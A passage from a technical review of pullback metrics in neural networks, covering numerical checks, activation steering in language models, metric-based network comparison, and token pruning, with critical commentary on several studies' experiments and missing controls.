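The pullback metric computes lengths from J^T J, whose eigenvalues are the squares of J's singular values. The eigenvalues of J itself can misstate how much it stretches a step. For example, the Jacobian with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but it sends (0, 1) to (10, 1), which is about ten times as long. Its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099. The absolute values of the eigenvalues equal the singular values if J has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If J maps between spaces of different dimensions, it has only singular values, because eigenvalues are defined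 only for square matrices.

The same difference appears in the language models. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each average Jacobian that corresponds to the 10 in this example, without changing the eigenvalues. In Llama, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

### Numerical checks

Finite differences introduce two errors, one from the size of the step and one from rounding. In the three-unit network, the slope of the first unit at x = 1 is 0.1413, but a central difference with a step of 0.1 gives 0.1447 and a one-sided difference gives 0.117. A smaller step reduces this error but increases the rounding error. Wang and colleagues note that repeating their products gives the same result to machine precision, but repetition reproduces both errors. A better check is to halve and double the step and see whether the result changes. Another is to compare u^T (Jv)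 with (J^T u)^T v for random u and v. The two must be equal, and the second can be computed without finite differences.

Low precision makes the rounding error worse. A step of ε = 0.0001 along a unit direction spread evenly over 4,096 entries changes each entry by only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values near 1 are at least 0.004 apart, so an entry of size 1 would not change at all, and the difference between two evaluations could come out as zero. At 32 bits, rounding can still distort the change by about 4%. Repeating a few products at higher precision reveals the rounding error.

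Computed determinants can be inaccurate when an eigenvalue is tiny. If Jd₁ is (1, 0) and Jd₂ is (1, 0.0001), the parallelogram they span has area 0.0001. But the last entry of the 2 × 2 metric is 1.00000001, which rounds to 1 at 32 bits, so the computed area is zero. Richards calculates these small matrices at 64 bits. Subtracting from Jd₂ its projection onto Jd₁ and multiplying the length of the remainder by the length of Jd₁ also gives the right area, even at 32 bits. For more than two directions, the product of the singular values of JD gives the volume.

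If a step may be too large for the linear approximation, one can again compare the predicted change with the actual one. The computed direction can be accurate even when the predicted size of the change is not. In a synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps whose median size was 82 to 1,183 times the radius within which their theory guarantees an accurate KL divergence, yet the direction they computed had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best one. This result may not carry over to real networks.

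## Testing the metric by intervening on activations

A description of a network's geometry, such as its effective rank or its curvature, is hard to prove wrong because it makes no prediction about the network's behaviour. Intervening on activations is a harder test of the metric. For example, two changes to an activation might turn "run" into "runs" equally well, with one half as long as the other under the pullback metric. If the metric measures what matters for the model's behaviour, the shorter change should disturb the model's other predictions less. We can test this by making each change separately and comparing how much those predictions shift.

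G must correctly predict the output's response to small enough steps, but only experiments can show whether it also does so for the much larger steps that steering requires.

### The best step for a fixed change

Wang and colleagues treat steering as an optimisation problem. They score a concept by β · λ, where λ is the activation at the last layer and β is a direction that separates, say, "runs" from "run". At an earlier layer, the gradient of this score is q = J^T β, so a small step d changes the score by q · d. Among all steps with q · d = ρ, they look for the one that changes the model's prediction least. They measure that change with the Fisher pullback G, so they minimise ½ d^T G d.

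The gradient of this cost is Gd. At the best step it must be parallel to q, since otherwise a small sideways move would lower the cost without changing the score. So Gd = νq for some number ν, and the condition q · d = ρ determines ν. The result is

d = ρ G⁺q / (q^T G⁺ q).

The pseudoinverse G⁺ inverts G along directions with non-zero length and maps null directions to zero. The formula assumes that q has no component along a null direction. Otherwise, a step in that direction would change the score while having zero length under G. In practice, FishBack adds αI to G, with α equal to the median positive eigenvalue.

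With a flat metric, G is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to d = ρq / ‖q‖², a step along q itself.

In the three-unit network at the origin, let the concept score be the activation of the second hidden unit, and let Euclidean length in the hidden layer measure the disturbance. Then G has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), and q is (0, 1). The flat step is ρ(0, 1), with squared length 2ρ² under G. The best step is ρ(−0.2, 1), with squared length 1.8ρ². The best step lowers x slightly because raising y also raises the third unit, and lowering x partly offsets that increase.

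The flat step therefore costs 11% more. In general, the ratio of the two costs is

(q^T G q)(q^T G⁺ q) / ‖q‖⁴.

If q is an eigenvector of G, the ratio is 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most (a + b)² / (4ab), where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. This limit is 1.36 in the example. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue is typically at least about 50 million times the smallest, so the limit is over 10 million, which is too high to be much use for predicting the gain.

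### The test on verb forms

The test covers changing a verb from its base form to any of three others, as in "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues searched web text for positions where the model's three most likely next tokens all came from their list of verb forms and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Fewer than 1% of the passages qualified.

They steered each case until the new forms had 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms. At each level they calculated the off-target KL, which is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after steering for all tokens outside the list, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

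The most informative comparison is with a Euclidean ablation, a version of FishBack that replaces G with the identity matrix and so steers along q. The procedure and q stay the same, which isolates the metric's contribution. The table gives the ablation's off-target KL divided by FishBack's for four layers of GPT-2 Small and an early and a middle layer of each larger model. A ratio above 1 favours FishBack.

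| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Interquartile range | 1.03 to 1.82 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 1.38 to 4.84 |
| Cases where FishBack did better | 80.1% | 70.3% | 86.7% |
| Number of cases | 366 | 236 | 165 |

The metric helped in all three models, but not in every case. In Llama-3-8B, the flat step did better almost 30% of the time. The ablation is a strong baseline because q already contains the Jacobian. The table therefore measures the added benefit of using information about how every other prediction responds, in addition to how the concept responds.

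The Qwen3-8B figure covers only cases where both methods reached the targets. FishBack reached 75% of the targets at the early layer and 68% at the middle one, while the ablation reached 36% and 23%. Wang and colleagues say the ablation falls short because it moves too slowly along the concept. But to first order, a step along q changes the score at least as much as any other step of the same length. The failures must therefore come from larger steps, where the linear approximation breaks down, or from how the procedure sets the step size.

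FishBack also beat five established steering methods, which move along a fixed direction such as the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. The median ratios ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 in the larger models. The median ratios against the best of the five methods in each case were 1.25, 1.64 and 1.49. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the metric, because the other methods use neither the metric nor q.

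Another control shows that the metric also needs the Jacobian. Wang and colleagues replaced G with H, the Fisher metric of the last layer, without pulling it back. This raised off-target KL above FishBack's by median factors of 1.35 to 2.72 across the layers of GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 across those of Qwen3-8B. (In Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached every target to support a conclusion.) So FishBack's advantage does not come from adding an arbitrary sideways movement to q.

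### The deepest layers

The advantage over the flat step was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter metric, which lowers the limit on the possible gain. But the ratio of the metric's largest to smallest eigenvalue in Llama-3-8B was about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, and only layer 16 showed a clear advantage. Even the lowest ratio they measured, 2,900, allows a gain of over 700-fold.

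They also found that the gain at these deepest layers was larger when q pointed in directions where a step of a given size is longer under the output metric, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2 Small's deepest layer the correlation was −0.41, which they do not explain.

The way FishBack applies its step suggests another cause. The direction it solves for can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take enormous steps. FishBack therefore fixes this component at 0.3 of the step's length in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. The rest of the step follows the part of the solution perpendicular to q.

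This rule can make the sideways part much too large. In the three-unit example, the best step is 98% along q. Reducing that share to 50% gives the step ρ(−1.73, 1), whose squared length is 13.5ρ², nearly seven times that of the flat step.

For a fixed change in the score, the quantity being minimized is a quadratic function of the size of the sideways part. Doubling the ideal sideways part therefore makes the step no better than the flat one, and enlarging it further makes it worse. Wang and colleagues report the median cosine between q and the solved direction at each layer, from which one can calculate how much the rule enlarges the sideways part. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons in which FishBack did significantly better, with one comparison for each pair of concept and rival method.

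| Model and layer | Cosine with q | Sideways part relative to the solution | Significant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 16 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 1 of 18 |
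| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 0.68 | 1.6 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 0.87 | 3.1 | 2 of 18 |

The advantage disappears at exactly the two layers where the factor is well above 2. The match is imperfect at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and the factors are rough because they come from medians and because the αI term pulls the solution towards q, so the ideal sideways part under G alone may be larger. But the failure at the deepest layers may be due to the rule rather than the metric. Rerunning those layers with the solved direction would settle this. Since the cosines are above 0.8, the steps would not need to be enormous.

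### What the off-target measure leaves out

FishBack minimizes the change in the whole prediction, but the experiments measure only the change outside the list of verb forms (off-target KL). Wang and colleagues prove that the two goals agree if the prediction separates into a choice of verb form and a choice of content, such as which verb. They also say that off-target KL is the main part of the change in content when the listed tokens have little of the total probability, and that this holds in all their test cases.

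It can't hold, because the experiment used only positions where three listed tokens together had at least 70% of the probability. Off-target KL covers only the other tokens, which therefore started with at most 30%. If steering turned "run" into "walks", off-target KL would not count the shift from one verb to another as a disturbance, since both tokens are on the list. Calculating how much the mix of verbs changed would capture such shifts and needs only the predictions the experiment already produced.

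The second-order approximation itself also lacks a direct test. Wang and colleagues say they check its accuracy on real models, but their reported numerical study uses a small synthetic softmax model. In that model, the flat step caused a median of 1.82 times as much total KL divergence as the Fisher step. For the real models, the lower off-target KL shows that G often picks a better direction, but it doesn't show that ½ d^T G d correctly predicts the size of the change.

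### Steering along a line or a curve

FishBack chooses a direction at each step, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues ask which path to take from one activation to another. The shortest path is a straight line under the flat metric. The density metric assigns greater length to paths through regions with few activations, so its shortest path bends to follow the activations that the model normally produces. The shortest path under the pullback metric depends on the model's outputs along the path.

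They studied Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and on similar tasks for months, letters and ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. This gave one centroid per answer, ranging from 7 centroids for weekdays to 91 for ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the centroids in a 64-dimensional subspace, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months. They fitted a second curve, called the behaviour curve, in the same way to the average output distributions.

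To steer the model, they replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the outputs. Their output energy is the sum of the distances from each output to the nearest point on the behaviour curve. A low energy means that the outputs resemble those the model produces without steering.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the behaviour curve: activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
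| Same correlation: straight line between activations | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Output energy: steering along the activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Output energy: steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes tokens that were not weekdays became the most likely. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the orderly progression along the curve was not guaranteed, since a path through activation space could have produced messy changes unrelated to the order of the days.

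The correlations are less impressive than they look. Distances along any two curves through the same points in the same order will correlate strongly if the points are fairly evenly spaced. For 24 letters, the correlation would still be about 0.98 if the gaps between neighbours varied threefold on both curves and the two sets of gaps were unrelated. The straight-line figures also compare a direct distance between activations with a distance along a curve of outputs. Comparing direct distances in both spaces would be fairer.

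The energies are better evidence because they come from actual interventions, but the two steering methods differ in both the path they follow and how much of the activation they replace. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64-dimensional part of the activation and kept the rest from the prompt, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages. Some of the straight path's higher energy may therefore come from losing information about the prompt. Steering in a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would separate the two effects.

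Wurgaft and colleagues found similar results for positions on a grid that the model learned from its prompt, where steering could change the row or column separately. They also steered a small video model that predicts the movement of a car. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.996, but the curves were bound to be closely related because they had defined the model's output distribution over positions by the distances from its activation to points on the activation curve. The decoded video frames, which show the car moving smoothly up the hill, are more convincing evidence.

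### Working back from chosen outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 output distributions along the behaviour curve between two answers and searched for activations that would produce them. They started from a straight line and adjusted 10 control points until the model's outputs matched the chosen ones as closely as possible. They restricted the search to the 32 dimensions along which the task's activations vary most.

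The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. R², which is 1 if a path lies exactly on the curve, was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 for straight lines.

Although they call these paths pullbacks, they did not calculate the Jacobian metric or look for its geodesics. They matched activations to outputs they had chosen beforehand, which already passed through the days in order. The result shows that producing the outputs in this order tends to require activations near the curve, but not that shortest paths under a pullback metric follow the curve.

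Such paths may take a different route. Suppose the model is certain of its answer on each day. Under the Fisher metric on all output distributions, the direct path from Monday to Wednesday has length π and passes through mixtures of those two days, while the path through Tuesday has length 2π. If the activations can produce the mixtures, the shortest path under the pullback metric does not pass through Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by measuring output lengths along the behaviour curve, where no shortcut exists, but most activations produce outputs off that curve.

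Matching the outputs also doesn't fully determine the path. The weekday distributions have eight classes and so seven independent numbers, while the search had 32 dimensions. At least 25 independent directions at each point therefore had no first-order effect on the match. The path's position in those directions depended on where the search started and, for the other three tasks, on a penalty for activations of unusual size. R² also doesn't measure movement outside the few dimensions that the activation curve occupies. An R² of 0.77 is good evidence that the outputs constrain the activations, but it does not measure how closely two metrics agree.

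### Steering with a learned metric

Oozeer and colleagues searched for shortest paths under a pullback metric, using their learned encoder in place of the model's last layers. They ran the same four tasks and compared the paths with a straight line and with a curve through the centroids. Their energy measure is also a distance from the behaviour curve, so lower is better. The table also lists the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

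| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy: curve through centroids | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy: learned metric | 0.0085 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability: line or curve | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| Target probability: learned metric | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

The learned metric gave much more natural outputs for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. It led to a higher probability of the target answer on every task.

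The target probability is not evidence for the metric, because it depends only on the last activation, not on the path to it. It differs between methods because the learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the line and the curve replaced only a 64-dimensional part. A straight line between the same two full activations would have ended at the same point and given the same target probability. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge the unequal treatment and list a control with this full-activation line as future work.

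The energies may have the same explanation. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64-dimensional part instead, the paths did no better than the straight line for any of the 15 encoders they tested on weekdays or the 7 on months, including several trained on output distances. Changing the metric made no visible difference when the replaced part was held fixed.

Oozeer and colleagues also steered with the exact Jacobian metric on weekdays. The energy, target probability and share of paths that ended with the right answer on top (76%) matched the learned metric's to every digit reported. They conclude that the encoder is a sound substitute. But the results would also match if neither search had moved far from its straight starting line, so this experiment, too, lacks a needed comparison with the full straight line.

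The baselines are another reason to doubt the twelvefold improvement on weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the same kind of 64-dimensional part at the same layer and steered the model cleanly through the weekdays. In Oozeer and colleagues' version of this method, a weekday was the most likely token at only 5% of the points. If Oozeer and colleagues' energy is an average over the 50 points, as its formula implies, Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday result comes to about 0.007 on the same scale. That is slightly better than the learned metric's result and about 15 times better than that of the curve the learned metric was compared with. Differences in the prompts or the model might explain why the two versions of the method performed so differently.

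An inaccurate encoder might explain the poor results for letters and ages, but even a perfect one could produce them, because the shortest path between two distant ages may skip the ages between them. The learned paths visited only 28% of the intermediate answers for letters and 14% for ages, compared with 63% for weekdays and 50% for months. The energy measure penalizes such shortcuts because the behaviour curve passes through every answer in turn, so a path can follow the pullback metric well and still score badly.

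### Sensitivity and meaning

FishBack's ablation is the best evidence of the three that the metric helps, because it changes the metric and keeps nearly everything else the same. FishBack also succeeds at early layers, where a change has to pass through most of the network before it reaches the output. But it tests only three concepts, all English verb endings, and only on a single next token in passages chosen so that a verb is almost certain to follow.

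The tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages are also narrow because the concept in each is the answer itself, and the researchers intervened only a few layers before the model outputs it. Activations at that point have to be organized by answer to some degree. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their method has not yet been tested on more abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which affect whole replies and have no list of tokens to represent them. The number of centroids also limits the tests. When a smooth curve is fitted through seven average activations, its shape between them depends largely on the fitting method.

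Even a perfect result on a wider range of concepts would not show what the activations mean. For example, when a model is asked which day comes four days after Monday, changing Monday to Tuesday in its representation moves the answer from Friday to Saturday, and so does changing four to five. If the two changes have the same first-order effect on the output, the output pullback metric gives them the same length, and the difference between them is a null direction. Steering could succeed with either change, even though one alters the starting day and the other alters the number of days.

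A researcher can distinguish the two changes by extending the prompt to ask which day the count started from, since only the first change should alter that answer. The metric pulled back from that answer would give the two changes different lengths, but the researcher has to know which question to ask.

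## Using the metric to compare inputs and networks

The steering experiments used the metric within a single network. Researchers also use it to compare networks, images, parts of images, and sentences. How well these comparisons work depends on which differences between representations change the metric.

### Flat sheets and rolled sheets

The intrinsic geometry of a surface consists of the lengths and angles measured along it. Its extrinsic geometry is the way it sits in the surrounding space. Rolling up a sheet of paper changes only its extrinsic geometry.

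Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, illustrate the difference with two maps from a square on which x and y run from −1 to 1:

(kπx, y, 0) and (cos kπx, sin kπx, y).

The first map keeps the square flat and stretches it along x. The second wraps it k times around a tube. If length in the target space is Euclidean, both maps give G the rows ((kπ)², 0) and (0, 1) at every point, so no length, area or curvature calculated from G can distinguish the two maps.

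A linear readout can still separate different classes on the flat sheet and the tube. Let k be 1, and put the points with x between −½ and ½ in one class and the rest in another. On the flat sheet, the first class is a band with the second class on both sides, so no straight cut separates them. On the tube, a plane separates them because cos πx is positive for the first class and negative for the second. But if k is 2, x and x + 1 land in the same place on the tube, so no readout can tell the left half of the square from the right half, though a straight cut can separate the halves on the flat sheet.

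The information a linear readout can extract depends on the dot products between the activations for different inputs. If these dot products agree in two networks for every pair of inputs, the activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, and a readout that works for one network can be transformed to work equally well for the other. G contains only the dot products between the changes in activation caused by small steps from the same input, which is much less information.

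Procrustes distance is an extrinsic measure of the mismatch that remains after one network's activations are rotated and rescaled to match another's as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 to 1. The flat sheet and the tube have identical metrics, but the Procrustes distance between them is 0.79 for k = 1 and 0.99 for k = 5. Conversely, tiny but very steep ripples change the metric drastically but barely move the activations, so the Procrustes distance stays near 0. The ripples also barely change the output of a readout with moderate weights, so a large difference between two metrics may have little effect on the next layer.

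### Comparing two networks

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare networks by their metrics on a shared set of inputs, a method they call metric similarity analysis (MSA). At each input, the two networks have metrics G and G′. The method solves

Gv = λG′v,

where each λ is the squared length of v in the first network divided by its squared length in the second. The distance between the metrics at that input is

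1 − √(λ_min / λ_max),

and MSA averages this over the input manifold. The distance is 0 if one network's lengths are the same multiple of the other's in every direction.

For example, removing the third unit from the three-unit network changes the rows of G at the origin from (5, 1) and (1, 2) to (4, 0) and (0, 1). The step (1, −1) does not affect the third unit, so the step has the same length in both networks and λ is 1. The step (1, 4) is 1.5 times as long with the third unit as without it, so λ is 2.25. The distance is therefore 1 − 1/1.5, or one third.

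Rotating either network's activations or using different coordinates for the shared inputs leaves the distance unchanged. Multiplying one network's activations by a constant also has no effect, because it multiplies every λ by the same amount. The multiple of λ can even vary from input to input. If one network doubles all lengths near a decision boundary and the other doesn't, MSA doesn't detect this difference, although it is the kind of magnification that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues looked for. When the inputs vary in only one way, as with points on a circle, there is a single λ and the distance is always 0. With many input dimensions, the distance depends only on the two most extreme directions, so one direction that is nearly null in just one of the networks can push the distance close to 1.

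The method of comparing the metrics also matters. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that one version of it, with a very narrow Gaussian kernel and densely sampled inputs, depends only on the two pullback metrics. If one network's metric is the identity matrix, this version gives it a similarity of 0.8 both to a network that doubles every length and to one that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in the other. The MSA distance is 0 for the first of these networks and 0.75 for the second.

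Their main experiment used networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, trained to classify points in a square, some by rich learning and others by lazy learning. The rich and lazy networks had nearly identical representations as measured by Procrustes distance, but under MSA they differed by much more than networks of the same kind trained from different random seeds. When the researchers varied the type of learning, the number of classes and the seed, the MSA similarity between networks fell steadily as more of these settings differed. Two standard measures based on activations did not show this pattern.

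The separation comes from the metric, since the method uses the networks' own Jacobians and adds no encoder or extra features. But the method only recovers differences in training that the researchers already knew about. The near-perfect Procrustes match also suggests that a linear readout could extract much the same information from both kinds of network. A more demanding test would be whether MSA distance predicts which networks generalise, for instance to the patch of the torus that Brandon and colleagues left out of their training data.

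In a second experiment, networks had to remember two angles during a delay. The metric on the torus of angles stayed similar throughout the delay in a recurrent network but not in a state-space model, a related architecture whose memory evolves linearly. With time included as a third coordinate, MSA grouped the networks by architecture and by whether they had been trained. By a standard activation-based measure, a trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one.

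MSA needs access to the network itself, whereas activation-based measures need only recordings of its activity. MSA also needs an input manifold that researchers can describe. For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used a two-dimensional patch of blends between four text embeddings. Most of these blends don't correspond to any actual text.

### Describing images by their distances to other images

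Separately trained networks usually have unrelated activation spaces, so one cannot compare their activations entry by entry. An earlier method, relative representations, describes each input by a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. These lists are comparable across networks even if the activation spaces have different dimensions. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cosine similarities with pullback lengths.

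The method measures the length from an input to an anchor by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line between their latent vectors, decoding each point, and adding up the distances between successive outputs. The sum approximates the line's pullback length without requiring a Jacobian. Despite the method's name, the line need not be a geodesic, and a straight line in one network's latent space may correspond to a curve in another's. On 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR10, ranking pairs by the energy of the straight line gave almost the same order as ranking them by the energy of an optimised path (correlations of 0.99 and 1.00).

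The first test of the method used pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a latent vector and then reconstruct it. The task was to match one network's latent vector for each of 10,000 test images to the other network's latent vector for the same image. With few anchors, the pullback lengths gave nearly perfect matches on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of clothing images. They did better than cosine similarity and linear maps fitted to the anchors. With only five anchors, the matches were good enough to fit a linear map that let one network's decoder reconstruct images from the other's latent vectors.

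This result may have a simpler explanation. Both decoders reconstruct the same images, so the two ends of a path decode to nearly the same pair of images in both networks, and the pixel distance between them would also be nearly the same. The rival methods used only the encoders, so they lacked this information. Measuring the pixel distance directly between the two reconstructions would show whether measuring along the path adds anything.

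The other tests used four pretrained image models. These have no decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained a small network, called a head, on each model's features. One version of the head predicts an image's class, and it uses the Euclidean distance between its outputs. The other learns to recognise each individual training image, and it uses the angle between activations in its second-to-last layer as the distance.

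The table shows averages over all pairs of models. The retrieval score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct image in the list of candidates. The transfer score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on one model's lists of distances and tested on another's.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Retrieval: cosine | Retrieval: class head | Retrieval: image head | Transfer: cosine | Transfer: class head | Transfer: image head |
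|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers (10) | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.590 | 0.416 |
| CIFAR10 (10) | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.445 | 0.775 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
| CUB, birds (200) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.523 | 0.531 | 0.595 | 0.559 |
| ImageNet (1000) | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.501 | 0.479 |

The image head gave the best retrieval on every dataset. The class head gave the best transfer on every dataset except ImageNet, where cosine similarity beat both heads. Retrieval with the class head was worst on the two datasets with ten classes and improved as the number of classes grew, probably because ten class scores contain little information about which particular cat a picture shows.

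These comparisons do not separate the effect of the metric from the effect of training a head. The cosine baseline used the pretrained features directly, while both pullback versions used a head trained on class labels or image identities. On CIFAR10, the retrieval score was 0.047 with one head and 0.387 with the other. Yu and colleagues point out that the image head's angles are closely related to cosine similarity. A fairer baseline would therefore be cosine similarity calculated after the head. Without this comparison, the whole gain could come from the head.

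### Averaging matrices over a sentence

A simple way to represent a sentence is to average its tokens' activations. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) ask whether averaging local metrics preserves information that averaging activations loses. Their method, Riemannian Mean Pooling, starts from the 768 numbers that the ninth layer of BERT produces for each token.

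1. Train an encoder to compress each token's 768 numbers into 64 from which one can approximately reconstruct them.
2. Calculate the encoder's 64 × 768 Jacobian J at each token, form JJ^T, add a small multiple of the identity and invert the result.
3. Combine the matrices for a sentence into their Fréchet mean, the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them under a distance suited to matrices with positive eigenvalues.
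4. Turn this mean into a list of 2,080 numbers and give it to a linear classifier.

The matrix JJ^T is not strictly a pullback metric, as Konior and colleagues acknowledge. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the pullback metric J^T J, but its eigenvectors are directions among the encoder's 64 outputs, so it does not show which directions in BERT's activation space affect the encoder's output most or least. The encoder is also not part of BERT, so even J^T J would describe the sensitivity of the encoder, not of BERT's later layers.

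The method was tested on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a commonsense statement is true (CREAK), and whether one text implies another (RTE). The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the classifier receives | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
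| Average of BERT's activations | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Average of the encoder's 64 outputs, no matrices | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.630 |
| Matrices from an untrained encoder | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Riemannian Mean Pooling | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Riemannian Mean Pooling, with the first row's classifier | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.592 |

The full method beat the average activation by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three tasks. On RTE, nearly all of this gain came from the encoder, since averaging its outputs without any matrices gave 0.630. On the other two tasks, the encoder's outputs accounted for a little under half of the gain.

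The main comparison rescales each entry of the average activation before classification, but not the entries derived from the matrices. The last row, which is more damaging, uses the same rescaling and classifier for both. The matrices' advantage then shrinks to 0.009 on CoLA and 0.001 on RTE, neither of which is statistically significant, and on CREAK they do worse by 0.031. Konior and colleagues use this test to show that the larger number of features does not explain the gain. The test is evidence against that explanation, but it also shows that the gain depends on how the classifier treats the features.

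They attribute most of the improvement to the geometric averaging, because even an untrained encoder does well. But an untrained encoder's Jacobian is a random non-linear function of the token's activation, and averaging almost any non-linear function can preserve information that a plain average loses. For example, a sentence whose two tokens have the values −1 and 1 has the same average as one whose tokens are both 0, but the squares average to 1 in the first sentence and 0 in the second. Averaging 2,080 ordinary non-linear features of each token instead would test whether the metric contributes to the improvement.

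One of their own experiments gives a reason for doubt. Limiting the Jacobian to 16 random directions in BERT's activation space barely changed the AUC on CoLA, which was 0.784 with the limit and 0.783 without it. Limiting it to 16 directions chosen to follow the data manifold gave 0.776. The result therefore hardly depends on the directions in which the encoder is sensitive, although one would expect a useful metric to supply that information.

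A fourth dataset, FEVER-Symmetric, served as a control because it is designed to remove superficial clues to whether a claim is true. Konior and colleagues count their method's near-chance score of 0.507 as a success, but that score is an average over two groups of claims. Most claims have a near-identical twin with the opposite label, and if one twin is in the training data, a classifier tends to give the other the same, wrong label. The method scored 0.445 on these claims and 0.662 on the rest, so the average does not show that it found no signal.

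### Deciding which parts of an image to keep

Bond and colleagues compare parts of a single image. Most tokens in a vision transformer represent patches of the image, and dropping some tokens can save computation. The existing method ToMe merges tokens whose activations have high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the decoder, so Bond and colleagues instead derive each token's importance from the metric pulled back from the decoder's output.

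One method for dropping tokens early scores their importance using the 20 directions with the greatest pullback length. Each direction is a change to all the tokens at once, and a token's importance is its share in these directions, with longer directions counting for more. Calculating the scores requires running the decoder, which would defeat the purpose of dropping tokens early, so a small network with about 310,000 parameters is trained to predict them from the activations alone.

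Scoring tokens one by one can only work if the important directions concentrate on a few tokens, because a direction that changes all tokens equally gives them all the same score. Bond and colleagues measure concentration by the standard deviation of the tokens' shares divided by their mean. This ratio was 4.06 for the summary vector of DINOv2, where the small network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the true ones. For a model that estimates depth, the ratio was 0.026 and the correlation was about 0.20. The ratio therefore correctly indicated where scoring tokens one by one would succeed.

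Changing the target metric had little effect on the scores in the one case tested. For a model that predicts a camera's position and orientation, replacing Euclidean distance with one that respects the geometry of rotations gave almost the same ranking of tokens (a correlation of 0.995). The same model also estimates depth, but the sensitivity of its depth output was spread over too many directions for a small set to capture, with an effective rank of 282. Passing the features through an added compression network reduced the effective rank to between 30 and 53, but the metric then describes the decoder together with that network, not the original decoder.

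In the practical test, Bond and colleagues dropped half the tokens of a depth model without retraining it. The resulting increase in depth error was 25% smaller with their method than with a selection based on ToMe. When they dropped only a few tokens, ToMe remained competitive.

Here the metric does come from the model's own decoder, but it is hard to attribute the 25% saving to the metric. The test used depth estimation, the task on which the predicted importance scores matched the true ones poorly. Bond and colleagues explain that because these scores are weak, pruning for such tasks also relies on dropping tokens in several stages and adding them back before the decoder runs. Either of these steps, or some other signal that the small network learned, might account for part of the saving. Repeating the test with the exact scores and then with random ones, with the other steps unchanged,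 would show how much of the saving comes from the metric.

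## What changes when only the coordinates change

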